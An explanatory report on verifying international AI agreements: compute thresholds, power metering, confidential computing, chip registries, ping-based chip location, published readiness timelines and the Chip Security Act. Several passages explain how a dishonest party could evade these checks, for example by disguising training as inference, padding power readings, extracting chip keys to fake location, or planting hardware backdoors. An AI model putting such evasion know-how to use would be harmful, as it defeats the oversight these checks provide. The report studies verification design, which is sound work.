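# When instruments for verifying AI compute and AI models could be ready

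## What the instruments must measure, and what counts as ready

AI verification means checking, from outside, whether a claim about someone's AI systems, or the computers behind them, is true. Most proposals start from computing power ("compute"), because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count, find and meter chips. The EU AI Act already uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). However, companies report the figures themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the United States or Britain.

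Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each must check that data centres on the other's territory comply, but the owners guard the models, training data and code inside as some of their most valuable secrets. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a more ambitious agreement of this kind. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, according to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

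*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that must be convinced the verifier, terms taken from computer security. Under a mutual treaty, each state is both. The verifier needs assurance on four points: that the declared training and use of models happened as declared, that it complied with the rule, that the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large stock of chips exists outside the declaration. A cheat will choose the point where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at that point.

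### The quantities

The number and type of chips matter because they limit how much a party could compute. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 per cent of that peak, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 93 days. A rule can also cap processing speed (FLOP per second), as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, and then most of the measurement is counting chips. Location matters because export rules forbid advanced chips in particular countries and because inspectors need to know where to go.

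Rules refer to the FLOP actually used because compute is a rough proxy for a model's capability that a regulator can apply before the model exists. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability every year, so a fixed ceiling allows increasingly capable models unless the parties revise it.

Most chips in most data centres will be doing permitted work, so a rule may also depend on whether they are training models or running inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly passing data through the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Both use the same chips, and a ceiling on training doesn't restrict inference, so a developer could disguise an undeclared training run as inference for customers. Ansari warns that this boundary may not last, since developers can now gain extra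 capability by running a model for longer at inference.

Enforcing a rule requires identifying which model ran, because approval covers only one particular set of weights. If a company tests one model and deploys another, the safety test does not show that the deployed model is safe.

Finally, rules refer to the results of capability and safety tests because these come closest to measuring the danger, such as how far a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can yet determine such properties from the weights, so testers observe the model's behaviour instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for verification between parties. An instrument could confirm a test score without showing that a score below some threshold removes the policy concern, which Baker and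 colleagues treat as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Three tests of fidelity

An instrument's fidelity depends on how accurate it is when the prover is honest, how well it resists falsification by a dishonest prover, and how well it protects the prover's secrets.

Measurement error is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a data centre keeps a record of everything it computes, a fraction *p* of the records is false, and the verifier checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of detection, however large the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, which holds only if the prover cannot omit anything from the record or alter it afterwards.

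A power meter can be accurate and still be fooled. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the supply line should put an upper limit on how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assumed a perfect meter and asked how much work a prover could still hide from it. On an A100 running declared 16-bit work, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data being multiplied, which the prover chooses. The prover can choose data that needs only 1.10 picojoules per operation, while the verifier must allow for 2.19. This leaves up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, enough for about two hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

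After allowing for idle power and the machine time that the hidden work needs, they calculate a worst case of 1.16, meaning that the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed one because the 8-bit format runs faster. Real schedules might not reach this upper bound, but a cheating schedule that they ran hid 0.41 on the same measure.

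The verifier can lower this bound by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the resources it actually uses. If the verifier also knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, the bound falls to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power lower it to 0.059. Without the clock speed, which no deployable method can measure, the bound stays near 1. Rerunning the work also requires the verifier's hardware to receive the prover's code and data, so it makes falsification harder but reduces secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff", and Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification to be fundamentally in tension. One way to address this is to use a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides accept as secure, but the two sides would then have to agree on the cluster as well.

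Keeping tests secret also protects the verifier. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test.

Attempts to satisfy both sides often use two technologies. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip where code runs without even the machine's owner being able to see it. Attestation is a statement of what the chip is and which software it is running, signed by the chip with a secret key built in at manufacture. Together they let two parties inspect a test program in advance, run it on a private model and learn only the result. The industry sells this combination as confidential computing. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in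 which more than one side had private data.

There seems to be no agreed numerical standard for how reliable these instruments must be. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence, but only as an example of what a verifier might deem sufficient. Ansari found no published study that gives the rate of false alarms when a verifier infers training from power draw. Nuclear inspectors had a clearer standard. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They used a radiation detector to distinguish the two by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts could check that measurement against objective standards, whereas AI has no equivalent for harmful outcomes that have yet to occur.

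A single limit on error would be hard to set anyway, because the tolerable error depends on how much computing it could hide. Kimpson and colleagues' best error figure for one chip is 0.059, and they leave open whether it carries over to a data centre. If it did, the error in a data centre of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,900. Baker and colleagues already count the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months as large-scale.

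What counts as ready also depends on time. In Gan's model of a pause, a state that falls behind needs warning early enough to respond. The time available to respond starts at 12 months and shrinks to 5.74 after two years, because both sides keep adding chips while the frontier stands still. In his example, cooperation stops being worthwhile when that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 32. The inputs are illustrative, but the trend is plausible, so an instrument that is adequate in the first year of an agreement may be too slow or too expensive in the third.

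### Whom the instrument must withstand

A cooperative company wants to be believed, so it needs an instrument that has a small error and does not leak its models. Resistance to a determined attack matters less. Harack thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. A company that wants to avoid its reporting duties is a harder case, though Ansari places it in the lowest of his three tiers of adversary. It would probably alter firmware or disguise its workloads. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check help considerably against both.

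To detect smuggling, an instrument mainly has to measure a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) divides the checks on exported chips into where they end up, who has them and what they are used for. A chip held by a buyer in a prohibited country violates the export rules whatever model it runs. But smugglers have physical access to the chip. They most resemble Ansari's middle tier, well-resourced groups in permissive jurisdictions, which can buy equipment that disturbs a chip's voltage at the critical moment or reads secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. The defence succeeds if getting round it costs more than obeying the rules.

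A state can do all of this and also controls the building, the power supply and the law. Its laboratories can open a chip and edit the circuits, but they could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari regards a backdoor planted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat, since it would spread through a whole production run. Harack would not rely on today's confidential computing to withstand the United States or China.

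No one expects hardware that such an opponent cannot break. Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later. This works against what *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calls a "covert adversary", who exploits any gap but complies when detection is likely. It is inadequate against a state that expects to win before anyone can react.

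### Four meanings of "ready"

In the least demanding sense, an instrument is ready when a working prototype exists. Ansari grades mechanisms on four steps adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from concept to proven operation. The steps are speculative (level 1), requiring research and development (2–3), near-term (4–6) and currently deployable (7–9).

A second meaning of "ready" is that a version has survived serious attack, since a prototype may still fail against someone who tries to fool it. Workload classification, which infers from signals such as power draw and network traffic whether chips are training a model, has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari rates it deployable where the operator cooperates but only near-term where the operator evades, because nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise.

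"Ready" can also mean installed on most of the chips that matter. The limit may then be finding the chips rather than building the instruments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services should be able to locate more.

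The last meaning of "ready" is that both sides accept the instrument, which engineering alone cannot ensure. Each side distrusts chips made by the other's industry, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could give enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary. Their own design tries to avoid this problem. A device on a data centre's cables sends the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the traffic, and a passive optical splitter lets the prover confirm that nothing else leaves.

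These stages need not come in order. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, though no one has shown that it can withstand attacks by a state. Cankaya and colleagues started with what both sides could accept, and so far they have a design specification.

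## The published estimates and how they were made

Few researchers have estimated how many years verification instruments would take, and their estimates have different endpoints. Some cover the time until chip firms have a hardened design, and others the time until the instrument is on a large share of the world's AI chips. Most count from when serious work begins, so converting them to calendar dates requires guessing when that will be.

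### Estimates in years

An early estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper proposes a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, is valid and up to date. It would also check the chip's operating licence where the rules require one, and would block the chip if any check failed.

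The estimate is based on how much of this already exists. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the functions, and Google uses such functions to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The three researchers therefore expect the remaining gaps to close with moderate effort. They think physical tampering is the main difficulty, and that leading firms could achieve adequate protection with 18 months to 4 years of "involved technical effort".

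The protection a chip needs depends on who holds it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests a rollout in stages. Firms would start with firmware updates for exported chips. They would then introduce tamper-evident chips, which are enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later chips that resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. Developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. Neither the rollout nor the timeline assumes a crisis. The main incentive would be commercial, with the US Commerce Department promising chip firms access to export markets if they built in specified security features.

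The estimate of 18 months to 4 years covers only development. Ansari cites the same CNAS report for a further 4 years until deployment is widespread enough. Together the two stages take 5.5 to 8 years, a total that does not appear in CNAS's own summary.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give far more numbers in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They reviewed the literature, talked to experts and estimated a range of years to "design and implement" each of several dozen mechanisms. Most of the estimates for registries, inspections and intelligence gathering are under a year, while those for mechanisms that need new devices or chips range from one to six years.

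These ranges assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many mechanisms would need thousands of people to put them in place. Scher and Thiergart assume that this is easy too, so most of the estimated time is for research and development. They rate technical difficulty separately. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means it is politically intractable or a very difficult technical project. They rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible but still allow 1 to 5 years for them, because some versions require replacing the AI chips.

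Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and describe most of their estimates as quick, preliminary and low-confidence. The estimates are also somewhat uneven. In their table, they give 2 to 5 years for a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They note there that inspectors could fit it to existing chips. In a later passage, they give 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. The table may refer to a fuller design, but a reader could quote either range as their estimate.

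However, they say the mechanisms should aim to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, even for an opponent with the skills of the most advanced states, physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evasion. In principle, then, their ranges cover the time needed to get beyond a working prototype to a version that is in use and can withstand a state.

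*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres "within a few years" if they made serious efforts. It compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of such effort. The rating for rules on data-centre computation rises from "no" to "yes", for detecting and responding to computational emergencies from "no" to "maybe", and for regulating AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". Five years is the horizon chosen for the comparison, so the "yes" does not show that the work would take the full five years.

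Harack and colleagues based their estimate on optimistic assumptions about effort but deliberately pessimistic ones about technical difficulty. They assumed that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to cover those uses. One scheme intended to work under these conditions needs a trusted cluster and special verification hardware in data centres.

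### Readiness without a clock

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. He drew them from the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and from engineering work on hardware security, merging proposals that overlapped. Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented state of the mechanism, and where sources disagreed he took the more conservative view. He found that the mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature. These include metering inside the chip, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware.

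A readiness level measures how far the work has come, not how fast it is moving. Two mechanisms at the same level may be ready years apart if one fits into a chip firm's next product and the other needs a new factory process. The levels can still help check estimates given in years, because a range of 18 months is hard to believe for something that exists only on paper.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the literature. They conclude in their summary that states could "eventually" verify compliance through six largely independent layers. They give no dates for this, but list the problems that remain unsolved. The three technical layers are security features in the chip, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Until researchers make substantial progress on the listed problems, a cheater could probably evade all three.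 The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which rely on people and could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

The list for the network taps has three items: writing software that checks intercepted data against the declared work, designing and manufacturing the taps (or finding suitable existing ones), and building small trusted clusters. The list doesn't give planners a date, but it makes progress easier to judge than a range of years does, because outsiders can see whether anyone has completed an item.

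### An estimate with calendar years

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a personal forecasting blog, gives dates. The blogger reads the full CNAS report as allowing 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres. The total is 6 to 12 years from early 2026, which the blogger gives as roughly 2032 to 2037, although 12 years would run into 2038.

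Tamper-evident devices added to existing chips, combined with occasional inspections, would be less secure but could be in wide use sooner, after 3 to 8 years, or around 2029 to 2033. If firms wait for governments to draft the rules before making a full effort, both dates would be about a year later. The dates describe "what seems possible, not likely", and they also assume substantial funding and cooperation from chip makers, which the blogger does not expect at first.

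The blogger starts from a range that goes up to eight years, but CNAS's summary gives 18 months to 4 years for adequate protection. The longer range may apply only to the most hostile of the three settings. It may also already include deployment, since the upper ends of the two stages that Ansari reports add up to the same eight years. If it does, the blogger counts part of the rollout twice, and the tamper-proof version could be in wide use 3 to 7 years from early 2026, between 2029 and 2033.

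The post also reports that developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024. For mechanisms inside or beside the chip, Ansari relies on a source that found no functional prototypes. His conservative rule guards against exaggerated claims, but it can make a mechanism look further from use than it is.

### Two to five years, or more than five

The estimates differ most on new AI chips with stronger built-in security. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years, including the time until such chips make up a large share of the world's AI computing power. The two stages from CNAS add up to 5.5 to 8 years, so the ranges do not overlap.

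| Estimate for new secure chips | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | At least 2 years | More than 1 year | 2–5 years |
| CNAS, as reported by Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

The gap comes mainly from a disagreement about whether deployment takes a little over one year or four. The estimates of development time are similar. If deployment takes about one year, Scher and Thiergart's total leaves 1 to 4 years for development, close to the 1.5 to 4 years from CNAS.

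The two estimates probably refer to different amounts of coverage. Scher and Thiergart's ends when new chips make up "a large fraction" of all compute. This can happen quickly while the total stock is growing fast, even if every old chip keeps running. CNAS's deployment stage ends when use is "sufficiently widespread", in Ansari's words. Neither source gives a percentage. A state that fears a secret training run would also worry about the old chips, so it would need to wait longer.

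The estimates also assume different political conditions. A government acting with the urgency that follows a major terrorist attack could order firms to change their designs and owners to hand in old chips. CNAS relies on commercial incentives, under which new features tend to follow the ordinary product cycle. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Nvidia releases a new data-centre chip design about every one to two years, so a security feature that isn't ready for one design has to wait for the next.

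The lower end of Scher and Thiergart's range, two years, looks too short even on their own figures. They expect a chip with better security to take at least two years, including extensive testing and time for each side to become confident that the other has planted no backdoor. They expect new chips to take more than a year to become a large share of the stock. Done one after the other, these steps would take more than three years. Two years would be enough only if the steps overlapped or if today's chips needed little improvement, but they think today's chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

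More than five years therefore seems the better planning estimate for new chips under ordinary political conditions. Three to five years is plausible if governments force faster progress. Adding a device to existing chips avoids waiting for them to be replaced, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take 1 to 3 years. The secure processor can be much slower than an AI chip, which makes it simpler to secure and quicker to mass-produce. Installers would still have to find the chips and get physical access to them.

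The rough agreement on development time is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Aarne wrote the CNAS report with Fist and Withers, and both Aarne and Scher co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report for many of their chip mechanisms and thank Harack and Baker for discussion or feedback. Ansari and the blogger both take their years from CNAS. If the CNAS development figure is wrong, several of the others are probably wrong in the same direction.

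### Conditional ranges and forecasts

Most of these estimates give the time the work would take if someone began it in earnest. Turning them into forecasts, which give the chance that something will happen by a certain date, also requires estimating how likely someone is to begin the work in earnest, and when.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that governments start a crash programme in January 2028, and that otherwise nobody starts one before 2035. Suppose also that the programme is equally likely to finish at any time between two and five years after it begins. If started in 2028, it would have a one-in-three chance of having finished by January 2031, three years later. The overall chance that the instrument is ready by then is a third of 30 per cent, or 10 per cent. Someone who read "two to five years" as a forecast made in 2026 would expect the instrument to be ready by 2031 at the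 latest.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* contains forecasts in this sense, and they depend heavily on politics. The blogger gives a 50 per cent chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15 per cent if there are no government requirements or coordination among allies before then. The two figures are consistent only if the chance of such government action is at least 41 per cent, and that minimum assumes the action would make success certain. Cases without government action therefore account for at most 9 of the 50 percentage points.

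The other forecasts in the post concern the political steps themselves:

- The United States requires location verification for exported chips before 2028: about 50 per cent.
- The European Union requires some form of hardware mechanism before 2029: about 25 per cent.
- Allied countries coordinate on developing or deploying such hardware by 2030: about 35 per cent.
- The United States and China both sign an AI treaty involving such mechanisms by 2030: about 15 per cent.

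The treaty figure starts from a 19 per cent chance of a treaty on Metaculus, a website where users forecast events. It rises to about 30 per cent if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029, so in the blogger's view, working instruments and a treaty each make the other more likely. The blogger had no clear trends or base rates to use, relied largely on intuition, and says the result feels unreliable.

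Eighteen months from the publication of the CNAS report ended in July 2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still placed metering inside the chip at the research stage. This does not refute the CNAS estimate, because eighteen months was the lower end of the range and the period was to start with an involved effort by leading chip firms. According to the post, chip companies have not led the work on tamper protection so far.

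FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and none was active by the time of the post. Scher and Thiergart's upper limit of 200 experts for a year would cost $50 million, assuming $250,000 per expert. The FlexHEG projects stalled after spending less than a tenth of that sum, so we can infer little from them about whether 200 experts would have succeeded.

This protection from refutation is also a weakness, because "serious effort" is so vague that a defender can blame any failure on too little effort. The definition of "medium" feasibility is easier to test. If 200 experts worked for a year on a mechanism rated "medium" and still lacked the necessary innovation, the rating would have been too optimistic.

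If work starts late, a planner also cannot simply shift a conditional range by the length of the delay. The blogger points out that more capable AI could speed up the engineering. But if several years pass without a serious effort, there may be so many unprotected chips that deploying tamper-proof ones widely is no longer economically feasible. A range of 2 to 5 years estimated in 2024 may therefore be too long or too short for a programme that begins in 2030.

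### Instruments with several parts

Many instruments work only when all their parts do. If separate teams build the parts at the same time, the whole takes at least as long as the slowest part, and longer if one team has to wait for another. Scher and Thiergart break this rule once, when they estimate 1 to 5 years for checking declared training by rerunning parts of it, but 1 to 6 years for the trusted data centre where this must happen. By their own figures, the upper estimate for the whole check should be at least six years.

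Uncertainty about when each part will be finished pushes back the likely date for the whole instrument further. Baker and colleagues list three items for network taps. If each were equally likely to be finished at any time between one and five years from the start, independently of the others, each would have an even chance of being ready within three years. The chance that all three would be ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent, and it would reach 50 per cent only after about 4.2 years. The difference would be smaller if the parts shared a cause of delay, such as a lack of specialists, because they would then tend to be late together.

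Having several possible instruments shortens the wait. Baker and colleagues expect that any one of their six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance without the others, so states could begin with whichever was ready first. Scher and Thiergart add that more access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often replace missing technology. They therefore think many agreements could be verified even if states needed them very soon. But the vast majority of the approaches they describe still require years of research and development, so a state that refuses to let foreign inspectors in has to wait for the technology.

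## Counting and locating AI chips

Governments can start counting AI chips with paperwork and inspectors, without waiting for new hardware. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a chip registry or satellite surveillance would take less than a year to set up. They estimated 1 to 3 years for giving each chip a secure identity, and 2 to 4 years for checking a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to a signal.

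### Registries and inspectors

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, its buyer and where it is installed. Mobile phone networks already use something similar, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A network checks each handset's identity number against a central list and rejects phones that their owners have reported stolen. The number of entries in a chip registry would be manageable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, and that a few companies dominate their design and manufacture.

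Scher and Thiergart would rather track these chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because developers could spread a training run over many hard-to-find sites, whereas the chips all come from a few factories. Inspectors would use owners' declarations and site visits to establish where the chips are on a starting date, then make sure the chips stay there.

Keeping the registry up to date is harder than setting it up. Emily Tavenner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed her colleague Jacob Feldgoise about this in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He said that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. Cloud companies keep good records because they bill customers by chip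 type and hours of use, and Ansari rates this source as deployable now. But the records don't cover chips that a company or an army runs in its own building.

Inspectors can check the registry by sampling. Suppose it lists 10,000 chips at a site and the owner has secretly moved 200 of them. If the inspectors look for 200 serial numbers picked at random, they have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. Cameras can monitor the doors between visits. Scher and Thiergart think states could do all this immediately if they let inspectors in. But the sample would not reveal a chip that was never registered, and a serial number on a label is easy to copy, so they list secure chip identity as a separate task.

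### Power meters and satellites

A site's electricity use provides a rough check on the number of chips it declares. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips, each drawing at most 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site should then draw no more than 15 megawatts. If the meter shows 20 megawatts, the extra 5 could be running about 3,300 undeclared chips.

The inspectors can conclude much less from a reading below 15 megawatts. Some chips may be missing or idle, and an owner who runs the declared chips below full power can hide others while keeping the total under 15 megawatts. If cooling also makes the site's consumption vary by 10 per cent with the weather, the inspectors could overlook 1,000 extra chips. Ansari considers power monitoring deployable for such coarse checks, but inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power monitoring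 alone.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, so infrared images can help find undeclared data centres. But a useful site can be quite small. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large training run. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, each group would need 7.5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. Ansari gives a smaller example, the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

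Satellites can therefore give inspectors a list of places to visit, but they cannot count the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year is believable for starting such surveillance, but the surveillance might not find every site in that time. Epoch AI's search of public sources found the sites of only 15 per cent of frontier AI chips.

### Timing a signal

A chip could report its own position by GPS, which is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions. But satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Locating a chip from nearby mobile masts or wireless networks relies on similarly insecure infrastructure. IAPS therefore prefers delay-based location, also called ping-based location, which works as follows:

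1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in private key and returns the signature.
3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key replied, and that it did not prepare the reply in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature, and works out how far away the chip can be.

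Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each landmark server's measurement gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that someone cheating can add delay but cannot remove it. Added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious.

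The circle's radius is usually much larger than the true distance because cables take detours, data waits in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. IAPS puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the network of landmarks.

A verifier can get a smaller circle by assuming that the signal met the usual internet delays, but a dishonest owner could exploit this. An owner with dark fibre, a private cable free of other traffic, can reply faster than the verifier expects and make the chip seem closer than it is. The verifier can prevent this by calculating the circle from the speed of light in fibre instead. Radio signals travel through air even faster, at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, so a very cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 kilometres in the example above.

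Even that can be enough for export control. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If the chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,800 kilometres away, even if the signals travel at the speed of light, so it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The reply would have to arrive within about 1 millisecond, which requires a server in or very near the city and a fast connection to it.

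The method works only if the private key stays secret. Someone who extracts it can have an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur answer the server while the chip runs in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that a person with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

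### From estimate to product

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's 2024 IAPS report concluded that a software-only version for existing chips was feasible in the near future. They expected it to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, including the landmark servers. Their estimate is much more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's 2 to 4 years, but the two concern different tasks. Brass and Aarne had smugglers in mind, while Scher and Thiergart considered a state that would attack the chip to get its key. Brass and Aarne also left several problems of locating chips in general unsolved.

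Brass and Aarne were about right on the easier task. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software for its chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software, which customers could choose to install, used the chips' existing security functions and estimated their location from the signal delay to servers run by Nvidia. The company planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking into support for two older generations. The product, called Fleet Intelligence, appeared about a year after Scher and Thiergart published their range.

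Coverage is still low. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced it would make the software compulsory for some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

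Others have worked on the same method. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The software company GeoComply advertises a product on its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, but gives no test results there.

The industry's public statements have been a poor guide to whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, remembers its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". He admits they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Nvidia's decision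 to make its own software compulsory for some customers supports what Foster says.

CSET has compared the alternatives in most detail. Feldgoise and his colleagues asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inventory software and inspections by video or post were not secure enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious cases. Fleet Intelligence is both an inventory tool and a location check, so its value against smuggling will depend on whether auditors use the signal timing.

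### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the act. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. This wording favours existing software over new hardware.

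The committee's version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose how to check where chips are, although some press reports say that the bill would make chipmakers track them. The options include ping-based location and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules if they harmed American competitiveness. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. An earlier version, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, stated that it did not require a "kill switch".

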